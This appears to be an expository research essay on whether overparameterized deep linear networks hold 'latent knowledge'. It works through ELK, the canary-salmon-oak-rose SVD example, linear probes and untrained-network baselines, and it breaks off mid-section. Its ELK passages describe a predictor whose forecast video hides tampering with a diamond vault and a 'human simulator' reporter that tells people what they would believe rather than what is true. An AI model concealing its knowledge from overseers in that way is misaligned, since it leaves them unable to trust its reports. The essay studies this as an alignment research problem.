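# Latent knowledge in overparameterized linear networks

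## The question and the background it needs

A deep linear network is a neural network that multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, without the nonlinear functions that ordinary networks apply between multiplications. A single matrix could therefore compute the same function as the whole network. Researchers study these networks mainly because their training often has an exact solution, which is rare for neural networks. In AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, latent knowledge means information that a model holds and uses but does not report.

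The two subjects met in a comment thread. In early 2022 a reader commenting on the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced a contest for ways to get models to report what they know, asked whether there was any existing model whose latent knowledge people could be confident of knowing in full. One answer was that linear and logistic regression have no latent knowledge, but that a "fully linear 3 layer neural network" does, and so does a two-layer network "solving many related problems". (Linear regression predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs; logistic regression squashes such a sum into a probability.)

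The answer came without an argument, and it looks wrong at first. A three-layer linear network outputs weighted sums of its inputs, just as a regression does, so no one could tell the two apart from inputs and outputs alone. If only one of them has latent knowledge, the difference must lie in the layers between the network's input and output, or in how training shaped those layers.

### The diamond and the camera

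ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain the problem with a story about a vault. An AI system, the SmartVault, guards a diamond using many sensors and actuators. Its predictor is a trained model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people.

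Some of those sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal, while others let a thief take it and leave the camera showing a picture of a diamond. The predicted video looks equally good either way. The predictor has to get the video right in both cases, and it can only forecast that a diamond will stay on screen after a robbery if some part of its computation takes the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues write that, in this sense, the model "knows" about the tampering. The quotation marks are theirs, and explaining what the word could mean for a matrix takes some work.

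The first proposal for getting at this knowledge is a reporter, a second readout that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train it on simple scenarios, where they are sure of the right answers, and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. But two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator translates the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers are identical on the simple scenarios, so the training loss cannot distinguish them. They differ only when a plan is too clever for people to follow, which is when an honest answer matters.

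Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any proposal that fails on a small invented predictor, provided that predictor could in principle exist. The contest followed the same rule. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it drew 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, though most submissions explored approaches the center had already considered.

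By the same logic, a linear network could serve as a test predictor that takes very little compute, provided it has latent knowledge to elicit. Commenters in the thread cautioned that ELK proper begins to apply only to fairly capable models, because the weaker a model is, the harder it is to say what it "really knows". They also allowed that the spirit of the problem applies to very tiny models.

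### A network made only of matrices

A deep linear network computes y = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x, where x is a list of input numbers, each W is a matrix of weights, and L is the number of matrices. The product of all the matrices is called the end-to-end map, and it determines the output for every input. For example, if the matrices are single numbers, W₁ = 2 and W₂ = 3 give an end-to-end map of 6.

Most of the theory concerns networks with two matrices. The first matrix turns the input x into hidden activity, h = W₁x, and the second turns that into the output, W₂h. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) use this network to model how children acquire concepts in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*. They acknowledge that depth adds no expressive power here, since a shallow network can set its one matrix equal to W₂W₁ and compute the same thing. They study learning, which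 depth does affect.

Writers count a network's layers differently. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University count the input variables as the first layer, which makes logistic regression a two-layer network, and Saxe and colleagues likewise call their network with two weight matrices a three-layer one. Other writers count the matrices, so a three-layer network has three matrices and two hidden layers. The remark in the thread could follow either convention. Its second half suggests counting matrices, because if the input counted as a layer, a two-layer network would have no hidden layer and would just be a regression with several outputs. A network with one hidden layer and several outputs fits the remark under either convention, because it has three layers of units and its two layers of weights solve several related problems at once.

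Such a network is overparameterized when it has more weights than its end-to-end map needs, so that many settings of the weights give the same outputs. (Statisticians more often use the word differently, for a model with more parameters than data points.) If the weights are again single numbers and the end-to-end map should be 6, one weight is enough. With two weights, any pair on the curve w₁w₂ = 6 works, such as 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or −2 and −3. Every pair on the curve gives the same output, but the hidden value, w₁x, is different for each.

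### Four living things and seven properties

Saxe and colleagues illustrate their theory with a network that learns which properties a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose have. Their text lists five properties: moving, which the two animals share, and one unique to each item. The modes they then describe fit a table with two more rows, one for growing and one for having roots. The full table, M, is small enough to work through by hand.

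| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network receives each item as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the item's place, so the canary is (1, 0, 0, 0). These vectors are all equally far apart and contain no information about which items are similar, such as whether a canary is more like a salmon or an oak. The correct output is the item's column in the table.

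The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its rows in which no row is a weighted sum of the others. The rows for growing, moving and having roots together have rank two, because the row for growing is the sum of the other two. M has rank four, the maximum for a matrix with four columns. The end-to-end map of a network with k hidden units has rank at most k, so a network needs at least four hidden units to reproduce this table.

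The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits a matrix into rank-one pieces:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + s₄u₄v₄ᵀ

Each piece, called a mode, joins a pattern over the items, v, to a pattern over the properties, u, with a strength given by its singular value, s. All the patterns have length one, the four v's are at right angles to each other, and so are the four u's. Saxe and colleagues call v an object analyzer, because it places each item along some distinction, and u a feature synthesizer, because it gives the properties that go with that distinction. In general, the modes come from the correlations between inputs and outputs. With one-hot inputs, those correlations, summed over the four items, equal M.

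To find the modes, count shared properties. The canary has three properties, of which it shares two with the salmon, one with the oak and one with the rose. Doing this for every pair gives the matrix MᵀM:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The item patterns are the vectors that this matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, and each singular value is the square root of the stretch. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 in every entry, so one singular value is √7. The matrix scales (1, 1, −1, −1), which is positive for animals and negative for plants, by 3. For example, the canary's entry becomes 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The second singular value is therefore √3. The matrix leaves (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) unchanged, since 3 − 2 = 1, so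 the other two of the four modes have singular value 1.

| Mode | Strength | Pattern over properties |
|---|---|---|
| All items | √7 ≈ 2.65 | Grows 0.76; moves and has roots 0.38 each; the rest 0.19 each |
| Animal against plant | √3 ≈ 1.73 | Moves 0.58, has roots −0.58; flies and swims 0.29 each; has bark and has petals −0.29 each |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | Flies 0.71, swims −0.71 |
| Oak against rose | 1 | Has bark 0.71, has petals −0.71 |

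The two within-pair contrasts have equal strength, so any rotated mixture of them would work equally well. This report uses these two because they are easy to read. The other two modes are unique except for their overall sign.

Adding the modes back one at a time shows what each contributes. With only the all-items mode, the end-to-end map gives every item the table's average values: 1 for growing, one half for moving, one half for having roots, and one quarter for each remaining property. Adding the animal-plant mode gives the correct values for moving and roots. The canary and salmon still each have one half for flying and one half for swimming, and only the canary-salmon mode separates them. The total squared error starts at 12, the number of ones in the table, and falls to 5, 2, 1, and then 0 as the modes are added. Each drop is the square of a singular value. A network that starts training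 from very small weights goes through roughly these stages in order.

### How the network learns

The theory of linear networks mostly measures training error with squared loss, the sum of the squared differences between the correct outputs and the network's outputs. For the table above, with a conventional factor of one half, the loss is half the sum of the squared entries of M − W₂W₁. It is zero only if W₂W₁ equals M in all 28 entries. The data therefore determine the end-to-end map completely, and any remaining freedom is in how that map divides into W₁ and W₂.

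Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step it computes how the loss would respond to a slight change in every weight, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. In the earlier example of two single weights with a target of 6, if both start at 1 and the step size is 0.1, their product goes from 1 to 2.25, then 4.25, then 5.87. A lone weight with the same target, start and step size goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.95 and 2.36. Its steps shrink from the start, whereas the product speeds up before it slows down, because the step each weight takes is proportional to the size of the other. For the same reason, neither weight would ever move if both started at exactly zero.

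Shrink the steps towards zero and the path becomes a smooth curve, which mathematicians call gradient flow. For two matrices and one-hot inputs it follows a pair of equations:

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(M − W₂W₁)

dW₂/dt = (M − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Saxe and colleagues derive the general version by assuming a learning rate so small that the network sees many examples before its weights change appreciably. Learning then depends on the statistics of the whole set of items rather than on any single item. Their version averages over the examples, while the one above sums over them, but for four equally frequent items this changes only the speed of learning. The equation for a single matrix is dW/dt = M − W, and the entries of W do not interact. The pair above contains products of up to three weights, and each matrix's rate of change depends on the other matrix. So a model that is linear in its inputs has learning dynamics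 that are strongly nonlinear in its weights, and this nonlinearity produces nearly everything that distinguishes a deep linear network from a regression.

### Looking into the hidden layer

Two hand-built networks, each with seven hidden units, show how much the hidden layer can vary even when the outputs are identical for every input. Each has 77 weights for a map with 28 entries. In the "names" network, W₁ copies the four one-hot inputs onto four of the hidden units and leaves three idle, so the hidden layer contains only the items' names, and W₂ contains the whole table. In the "answers" network, W₁ is the table, so the hidden layer already contains the finished list of properties, and W₂ passes it along unchanged.

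The hidden kernel measures this difference. It is the table of inner products between the hidden activations of every pair of inputs, where each inner product is found by multiplying the two activations unit by unit and adding the results. A large entry off the diagonal means that the layer represents two inputs similarly. In the names network, every item has an inner product of 1 with itself and 0 with every other item, just as the inputs do. In the answers network, the kernel is the table of shared properties, with 3 on the diagonal, 2 between different animals or different plants, and 1 between an animal and a plant. Swapping or rotating the hidden units doesn't change the kernel, so it is a better guide to the representation than the individual units, whose roles in a linear network can be quite arbitrary.

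A linear probe, the other standard tool, is a linear classifier or regression trained on hidden activations to read out a chosen property. Bau (2026) explains in a lecture that we can expect properties to be readable this way because each neuron in a deep network is itself a linear readout, taking a weighted sum of other neurons' activations. For example, the property might be "animal", scored 1 for animals and −1 for plants. In the answers network, a probe can add the unit for moving and subtract the unit for roots. In the names network, it can add the canary and salmon units and subtract the oak and rose units. Both probes are right every time, but only one of the two hidden layers groups the animals together, so a perfect probe score doesn't show that a layer has this grouping.

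In a linear network, a probe and the simplest kind of reporter are both an extra row of weights applied to h, but they have different purposes. A researcher trains a probe to find out whether the activations carry a property whose correct values are already known, while a reporter has to keep giving true answers where nobody can check them. A regression has no h, so a reporter attached to it could read only the raw inputs or the final output. That is probably why the remark in the thread distinguishes regression from a network with a hidden layer.

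## What would count as latent knowledge

Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge, but an appendix to their report lists seven informal criteria for judging whether a model that answered A to a question really knew that another answer, A′, was better. The question must be unambiguous and about something in the real world (Z). A and A′ must be very different. Z must have effects that people can observe and roughly understand, and the model must understand how people use the relevant words. Z must also matter to the loss. The other two criteria concern the model's computation. Some feature of it must correlate robustly with Z, and that correlation must help cause the model's low loss. The same feature must also make the model's output on the input in question do much better in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would if A were right. Roughly, then, a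 model knows Z if its behavior depends on Z and this dependence lowers its loss.

Christiano and colleagues don't treat the listed criteria as necessary conditions, and they leave doubtful cases to human judgment. They can do this because the approaches to ELK they have examined all fail in cases where the model obviously knows the answer. A linear network is not an obvious case. It fails the language criterion because it has no language. The loss criterion is more promising because it can be checked by arithmetic. In any linear network that reproduces the table of living things, removing the animal-plant mode raises the total squared error from 0 to 3, so a hidden feature that carries this mode does lower the loss.

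### Latent for whom

The main theorem of *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) limits what feedback on behavior can achieve. The paper defines "latent" using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows show which variables affect which. Some nodes are decisions, and an arrow into a decision means that the agent has that variable's value when it decides. Those variables are observable for that decision, and all others are latent.

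A variable is latent only relative to an observer. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and the planet was a latent variable for all of them until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. Even observers with the same data can differ in how well they infer a latent variable. Friedl and colleagues imagine a drone that streams its laser range readings to a person who cannot interpret them. The shapes of nearby objects are latent for both, but the drone can estimate them much more accurately. They argue that "latent" in ELK should mean latent for whoever is asking the questions, a point that Christiano and colleagues left open.

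This definition makes a great deal latent. A network's seven outputs for the canary don't directly include whether it is an animal, but someone who sees them can work this out by subtracting the output for roots from the output for moving, which gives 1. If the network "knows" that the canary is an animal, that knowledge is hardly hidden. The definition therefore needs a further condition about what a questioner could work out from the outputs.

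Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) give such a condition for language models in *Inside-Out*. They take a question, collect plausible answers, and pair each correct answer with each incorrect one. A scoring method assigns each answer a number, and the model's knowledge under that method is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. External methods may use only the probabilities the model assigns to text, while internal methods may also use its hidden activations. The model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher fraction than every external one.

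One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers are correct, so there are eight ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. Ranking the answers by how likely the language model Gemma 2 9B is to generate them puts the correct answer first in three pairs. Ranking them by the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether each answer is true gets five pairs right, and a linear probe on the hidden activations gets all eight. Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's advantage over the best external method averaged 40%, with 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

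Nobody can try every external method. Gekhman and colleagues tried three, and a better one might narrow the gap. A deeper difference from ELK is that their definition doesn't require the model to use what it knows. An answer the model never produces may have little effect on what it writes, even if a probe ranks that answer highly. Under the ELK criteria, the model would count as knowing the answer only if the feature behind it lowered the model's loss.

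### Representation and belief

Philosophers and neuroscientists have long argued about when an internal state represents something. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a permissive view that underlies much work with probes. In the strong form of this view, a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict that property from the model's internal vectors.

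*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things that this view treats as one. A state can carry information, the information can be useful for a task, its format can be one that the rest of the system could use, and the system can actually use it. A rat looking for food in a maze might have an easily decoded record of the texture of the walls that doesn't help it find its way. Signals in the retina, by contrast, contain useful information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear decoder cannot extract it until later stages of the visual system have processed it. When a person judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many parts of the nervous system carry information about direction, and perhaps only some of them affect the judgment. Decoding cannot show which ones do, so researchers have to intervene on the activity and see whether the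 judgment changes.

Baker and colleagues decline to pick one of these as the true meaning of representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, is more definite and gives four conditions that together are enough, though perhaps not all necessary. The state R must carry information about a feature z, in the sense that the following quantity is above zero:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

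H(z) is the entropy of z, the average uncertainty about its value, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. In the running example, two of the four equally likely items are animals, so whether the item is an animal has an entropy of 1 bit. The hidden layer of the names network identifies the item, so it carries the full bit. The canary unit alone carries about 0.31 bits, since a 1 means the item is an animal but a 0 leaves one animal and two plants as possibilities.

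Yetman's exploitability condition requires that the system can adjust its behavior to the state in a way that fits the state's content. A map of Toronto meets this requirement if its owner can use it to navigate, but not if the owner can only use it to soak up spilled milk. Exploiting the information must also enable behavior that is robust to small changes in circumstances, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behavior. Without this causal requirement, almost everything would represent almost everything else, because correlations are so common.

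An earlier proposal by Harding (2023) gives three criteria for when a language model's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for a given task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Yetman objects to tying representation to one task, since owning a map should help explain journeys between any two places in the city. He also drops the misrepresentation criterion. A map that is wrong about everything except the highways still serves a driver who never leaves them, so behavior can succeed even when a representation is mostly inaccurate. The criterion isn't hard to apply to small systems, though. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies it to a small network that compares faces. If part of the network treats two different inputs as the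 same, this can naturally be called misrepresentation, and it may help explain why the network then outputs the wrong label.

Belief is more demanding, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for a belief-like representation. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, coherent across rewordings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the model's output. Each criterion is a matter of degree. They include coherence partly because of a test in their earlier work. Other researchers had trained probes that separated true from false statements with more than 80% accuracy, but none of the statements contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated versions, accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected a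 property that correlated with truth in the original data but was not truth. Coherence alone isn't enough, because a property such as "most Westerners believe this" can be nearly as coherent as truth.

### The five tests

In the linear case, a fact about the world or the current input counts as latent knowledge if it passes five tests.

| Test | What it takes to pass | Closest support |
|---|---|---|
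| Information | Some decoder can recover the fact from the network's internal state | Yetman; Harding; accuracy in Herrmann and Levinstein |
| Access | A linear probe is enough to recover it | Usable format in Baker and colleagues; the probe in Gekhman and colleagues |
| Use | The outputs depend on it | Christiano and colleagues; Yetman; Harding; Herrmann and Levinstein |
| Unreported | The questioner cannot recover it from the outputs | Gekhman and colleagues; Friedl and colleagues on whose view counts |
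| Fixed by training | It is not an accident of how the weights happened to turn out | Partial support in Christiano and colleagues and Baker and colleagues |

Hardly anyone disputes that information is necessary, but it is too easy to have, and in the running example access is too. Four items have 16 possible yes-or-no labelings, and a linear probe can learn every one of them in both the names and the answers networks, including pointless ones such as "canary or oak".

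The dispute over access is about which decoder to use. Baker and colleagues point out that a format is usable only relative to whatever will use it, much as an encrypted file is readable only to someone with the key. They add that linear decoding may be too strict a standard for brains, where single neurons can perform nonlinear computations. This concern doesn't apply to a linear network, because the next layer can extract exactly what a linear probe can. The linear test still excludes some information that the hidden units contain. Suppose two hidden units each take the value 1 or −1, in all four combinations, and the property is whether they match. The two values determine the answer, but any weighted sum of them has the same average over the matching cases as over the others, so no linear probe can separate the two.

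The sources disagree most about whether a network must use information in order to represent it. Suppose an idle hidden unit in the names network receives 1 from each animal and −1 from each plant, and sends nothing to the outputs. A probe on this unit would classify all four items correctly, yet deleting the unit would change no output. On the strong probing view, the unit represents "animal", but according to Yetman, Harding, and Herrmann and Levinstein, it does not.

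A fact can pass both the use test and the unreported test, because an output can depend on a fact without revealing it. In the SmartVault's concealed robbery, the predicted video shows a diamond and doesn't reveal the tampering. But if someone changed the predictor's internal estimate of the tampering and left the theft in place, the predicted video would show an empty pedestal instead.

The last test, whether training would produce the feature again from different starting weights, has the least support. Christiano and colleagues come closest to it when they require that the feature's correlation with Z help cause the low loss, which rules out features that merely happen to be there. Baker and colleagues report that some researchers want evidence that a historical process of selection supported a state's causal role. Neither requirement is quite the same as this test. Overparameterized networks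 need it because many different weights fit the data equally well. For example, when two weights only have to multiply to 6, a network with weights 2 and 3 doubles the input along the way, while one with weights 1 and 6 doesn't. It would be odd to say that the first network had discovered something about doubling. The idle unit is similar, since the error is zero whatever that unit holds.

### Weights and activations

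"The network knows that canaries fly" and "the network knows that this is a canary" are different kinds of claim. A trained network holds the fact about canaries in its weights, whatever the current input is, while the fact about this input exists only in the activations until the next input replaces it. Herrmann and Levinstein draw a related distinction between changes in a model's beliefs during training, as its weights change, and changes while it processes a prompt. They hesitate to require any stability across training.

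The robbery in the vault belongs to the second kind. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that works as a Bayes net, a graph of variables with probabilities linking them. The links hold general knowledge about cameras and thieves, while the tampering in this robbery has to appear in the values the predictor infers for that input.

With one-hot inputs, the two kinds of knowledge share the same numbers. The hidden activity for the canary is the first column of W₁, because the input multiplies every other column by zero. The two kinds need different tests, though. A fact about the current input varies from one input to the next, so its correlation with the activations is easy to measure. The fact that oaks have bark is the same for every input, so its entropy is zero and, by Yetman's formula, no activation can carry information about it. Testing for it requires some other source of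 variation. One option is to change the training table and retrain. If a table in which oaks had no bark would have led to different weights, then the weights carry the fact. Gekhman and colleagues, who set out to measure facts in a model's parameters, in effect vary the candidate answer instead, and read the activations that different answers to the same question produce.

### A regression and a lookup table

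When a linear regression with a single matrix, y = Wx, is fitted to the table of living things, training makes W equal to the table. Any latent knowledge would have to be in the outputs, the input or the weights. The outputs are the report itself, so they can't contain anything unreported. The input affects the outputs, and it may contain unreported facts if the questioner can't see it, but training didn't put them there. The weights are fixed by training and affect the outputs, but they fail the unreported test because anyone can present the four items one at a time and get back one column of W for each.

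A lookup table stores each input with its answer, so it can return only answers that someone has put in. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Some critics think that language models are little more than very large lookup tables. Yetman's evidence against these critics includes a model that learned to continue games of Othello from lists of moves. Researchers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, and it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games.

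A lookup table for the canary, salmon, oak and rose holds "canaries fly" in an accessible form and uses it, but the fact is not latent because the table reports it in full whenever anyone asks about canaries. The table has no entry for whether the canary is an animal, and no state that the canary and the salmon share. Changing "moves" from 1 to 0 for the canary would leave the salmon's entry unchanged. The information that the canary is an animal is present, since the item's name settles it, but it fails the test of use because retrieval depends only on which item it is, not on whether that item is an animal.

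The names network behaves differently from the lookup table under intervention, although it looks like the same table written as matrices. Its hidden activity for the canary is (1, 0, 0, 0) on the four working units. Subtracting half of the animal-plant pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) changes the activity to (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The output for moving then falls from 1 to 0, the output for roots rises from 0 to 1, and the output for growing stays at 1. The edited canary also has outputs of 0.5 for flying and −0.5 for swimming, which are odd for a plant, but the edit has moved the outputs in the direction that "not an animal" would suggest. The network therefore passes a standard intervention test of use for a grouping that nobody built into its hidden layer. This is almost unavoidable in a linear network, because a change along any hidden-layer direction that the next matrix does not cancel will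 change the outputs. In such a network, the test is good at excluding idle units but poor at showing that the layer groups the animals together, so it matters more whether training would have produced the grouping.

### Too simple to know anything

Herrmann and Levinstein's defense of language models only partly answers the objection that a linear network can't know anything because it just multiplies matrices. They respond to the claim that language models know nothing because all they do is predict sequences. They call this a mistaken inference from a system's goal to how it achieves that goal. Natural selection favored reproduction, yet people came to track the truth about many things. The objection to linear networks, however, concerns the mechanism as well as the goal, and that mechanism has no hidden sophistication.

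*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) offers a better comparison, between a thermometer and a rock. Both carry information about temperature, but arguably only the thermometer has the function of representing it. That leaves open whether the thermometer represents anything by itself or only for the person reading it. The height of its liquid is close to a linear function of the temperature, so linearity does not disqualify a system from representing something. Yetman's conditions also apply to any organized physical system, whether or not it is conscious of its representations. The five tests are similarly structural, requiring certain relations between a fact, an internal state, the outputs and the training, which a system can have without being intelligent.

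These tests set a lower bar than most philosophers set for knowledge. As Baker and colleagues note, most philosophers require something beyond a true and relevant representation, such as a justification. The tests also leave out the coherence and uniformity that Herrmann and Levinstein require for belief, so a linear network could pass all five without believing anything. That omission is reasonable for a network that handles no sentences, and Herrmann and Levinstein themselves say that these two standards have no counterpart for representations of linguistic properties in general. But the tests are much easier to apply. A few lines of algebra can show whether any function of a linear network's outputs recovers a given fact, whereas nobody can check every way of reading a language model's outputs.

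## The argument that a linear hidden layer adds no information

There is a short argument against looking inside a linear network at all:

1. Each hidden unit holds a weighted sum of the inputs, h = W₁x.
2. A linear probe with weights p takes a weighted sum of the hidden units, pᵀh.
3. Since pᵀW₁x = (W₁ᵀp)ᵀx, this probe always gives the same answer as a linear probe on the raw input with weights W₁ᵀp.
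4. So a linear probe can find nothing in the hidden layer that it could not find in the input, and depth adds nothing to find.

The first three steps are algebra, and they hold for any number of layers because the activity at every layer of a deep linear network is a single linear transformation of the input (Roberts and Yaida, 2021, *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*). For example, W₁ᵀp for the "animal" probe on the answers network is (1, 1, −1, −1), and anyone could write down those weights for the one-hot inputs without training a network.

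Ordinary networks can escape this argument in a way that linear networks cannot. Alain and Bengio (2016), who introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, start from the fact that no layer adds information about the input. This follows from the data processing inequality: if Y is computed from X, and Z from Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. Yet their probes were more accurate at deeper layers. In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, probe error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block they measured. They explain the improvement by comparing a picture of a lion with a printout of an image file. The printout contains more information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the picture.

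A linear layer can't make anything linearly decodable that was not already linearly decodable from its input, so the best linear probe on the hidden layer can do no better than the best linear probe on the input. The argument therefore applies to how accessible the information is, as well as to how much there is. ResNet-50 can make information more accessible because it has nonlinear steps.

### What an untrained layer already offers

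The converse is just as awkward for anyone who wants to treat a good probe score as a sign of learning. Suppose W₁ holds random numbers and has at least as many hidden units as there are inputs. Its columns are then almost certain to be independent, which means that no two inputs collapse onto the same activity and a probe can undo the scrambling. For any probe q on the input, the weights

p = W₁(W₁ᵀW₁)⁻¹q

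give exactly the same answers when applied to the hidden layer. A random seven-unit layer that has never met the table of living things therefore supports a perfect probe for "animal". It supports one for "canary or oak" too.

The width condition matters because a narrow hidden layer can lose information about the input. Roberts and Yaida give the extreme case of a hidden layer with one neuron, which reduces the whole input to a single number. With two hidden units, a network trained on the table does best by keeping the all-items and animal-plant modes, which lets a probe reproduce the labels 1, 1, −1, −1 exactly. Two random units would almost never allow this. Decodability can therefore be evidence of learning when a layer is too narrow to keep all the input information, but overparameterized networks usually have wide layers.

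Researchers have found similar results in nonlinear networks. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) studied SynFlowNet, a model that learns to build molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and known reactions. They trained linear probes to predict eleven chemical properties from the model's internal summary of each molecule. The probes did well, and the one for molecular size explained more than 99% of the variance. Performance dropped to chance when the labels were shuffled, so the probes were not just memorizing.

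The same probes were also run on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, using the same 32,054 molecules. Their scores were within 0.036 of those for the trained network on every property. For drug-likeness, the property that SynFlowNet's training rewarded, the probes explained 58.6% of the variance in the trained network and 58.1% in the untrained one. For molecular size, the untrained network scored slightly higher. Training had changed the network, since only the trained model could generate good molecules, but these probes could not detect the change.

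The control used a single random initialization, but a gap as small as half a percentage point is unlikely to become important with another. The number of labels is a more interesting limitation. Each probe learned from 80% of the molecules, or about 25,600 examples. With that many, a probe can easily find a property even in an inconvenient format, so the comparison doesn't show whether training made the properties easier to learn from a few examples.

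Earlier work had already decoded a lot of information from untrained networks. *What shapes feature representations?*, a 2020 study of image classifiers, reported that linear decoders could identify color perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. In another dataset, they identified shape and texture more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. Alain and Bengio found that an untrained network for handwritten digits reduced their probes' error from 8% to 2%. Most of that gain came from the first nonlinear step, so a random linear layer, which at best preserves what a linear probe can already decode, could not have produced it.

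Comparison with an untrained network can also provide evidence of learning. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), separate clusters for a number's remainder after division by 8 appeared in both a random encoder and a trained one, but clusters for the leading digit of a calculation's result appeared only in the trained encoder. The paper recommends two baselines, one using a random network and the other using only the input digits. It follows from the algebra that a linear probe on a wide linear layer can't outperform either baseline when labels are plentiful.

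### From "no new information" to "nothing to find"

The fourth step of the argument does not follow from the algebra. The hidden activity for the canary contains no information about which item is present beyond what is in the input, but it depends on W₁ as well as on x, and training may have put information about the whole table into W₁. If the trained hidden layer gives the canary and the salmon a larger inner product than the canary and the oak, it encodes a similarity that is absent from the one-hot inputs.

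A probe trained with unlimited labels doesn't need the hidden layer's record of which items are similar, because it can learn the right answer for each item separately. When only a few items are labeled, the probe's predictions for the rest depend on which items the layer represents similarly.

Work on probing increasingly treats access as a matter of degree. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates three questions: whether information is present, whether a linear decoder can extract it, and how much data or decoder complexity the extraction takes. Description length is one way to measure the third, because it counts a probe's complexity as well as its errors. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as replacing "can we extract it?" with "how easily can we extract it?" It also recommends comparing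 a probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on random ones. When all four living things are labeled, the two accuracies are equal in any layer wide enough to keep the four activities linearly independent, since a probe there fits every set of labels perfectly. In such layers, the access test for latent knowledge is informative only when it limits the number of labels.

### How the first matrix changes the price of a probe

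Probes usually come with a penalty on large weights, which keeps them from fitting noise. The standard version, ridge regression, chooses p to minimize

Σᵢ(yᵢ − pᵀhᵢ)² + λ‖p‖²

where yᵢ is the label of example i, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared probe weights. To compare this with a probe on the input, write q = W₁ᵀp. The errors then depend only on q, because pᵀhᵢ = qᵀxᵢ. In a wide layer many different p's give the same q, and the penalty selects the shortest of them, which is the formula given above for undoing a random layer. Its squared length is qᵀ(W₁ᵀW₁)⁻¹q. The ridge probe on the hidden layer is therefore identical to an input regression that minimizes

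Σᵢ(yᵢ − qᵀxᵢ)² + λqᵀ(W₁ᵀW₁)⁻¹q

An ordinary ridge regression on the input has λqᵀq as its penalty instead. (If the layer is too narrow for the inverse to exist, a pseudoinverse takes its place, and some q's become unavailable at any price.)

The hidden layer changes how large a penalty a probe incurs for each property, but if the layer is wide enough, the same properties remain available to probes. If W₁ stretches a pattern over the items, probes that use that pattern incur a smaller penalty, and if W₁ shrinks it, they incur a larger one. When the labels already determine q, a small penalty hardly matters, and the collapse argument is right in practice. When they don't, the penalty determines what the probe predicts for every unlabeled item.

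This also explains why two layers can have equally good probe scores but be organized differently. In a simulation in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), researchers trained a network to output the variables that had generated its data. Probes decoded those variables equally well whether or not training penalized the network's own readout weights. Without the penalty, however, a substantial part of the activations' variation lay outside the directions that encoded the variables. Penalizing the readout weights discourages faint encoding of a variable, because a faint signal needs large weights to amplify it.

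### Two labels and a salmon

The effect can be calculated for the running example once W₁ is fixed. One choice is the minimum-weight-norm network, which reproduces the table with the smallest possible sum of squared weights. That sum is about 12.8, compared with 16 for the names network and 19 for the answers network. Training from small initialization comes close to the minimum-weight-norm network.

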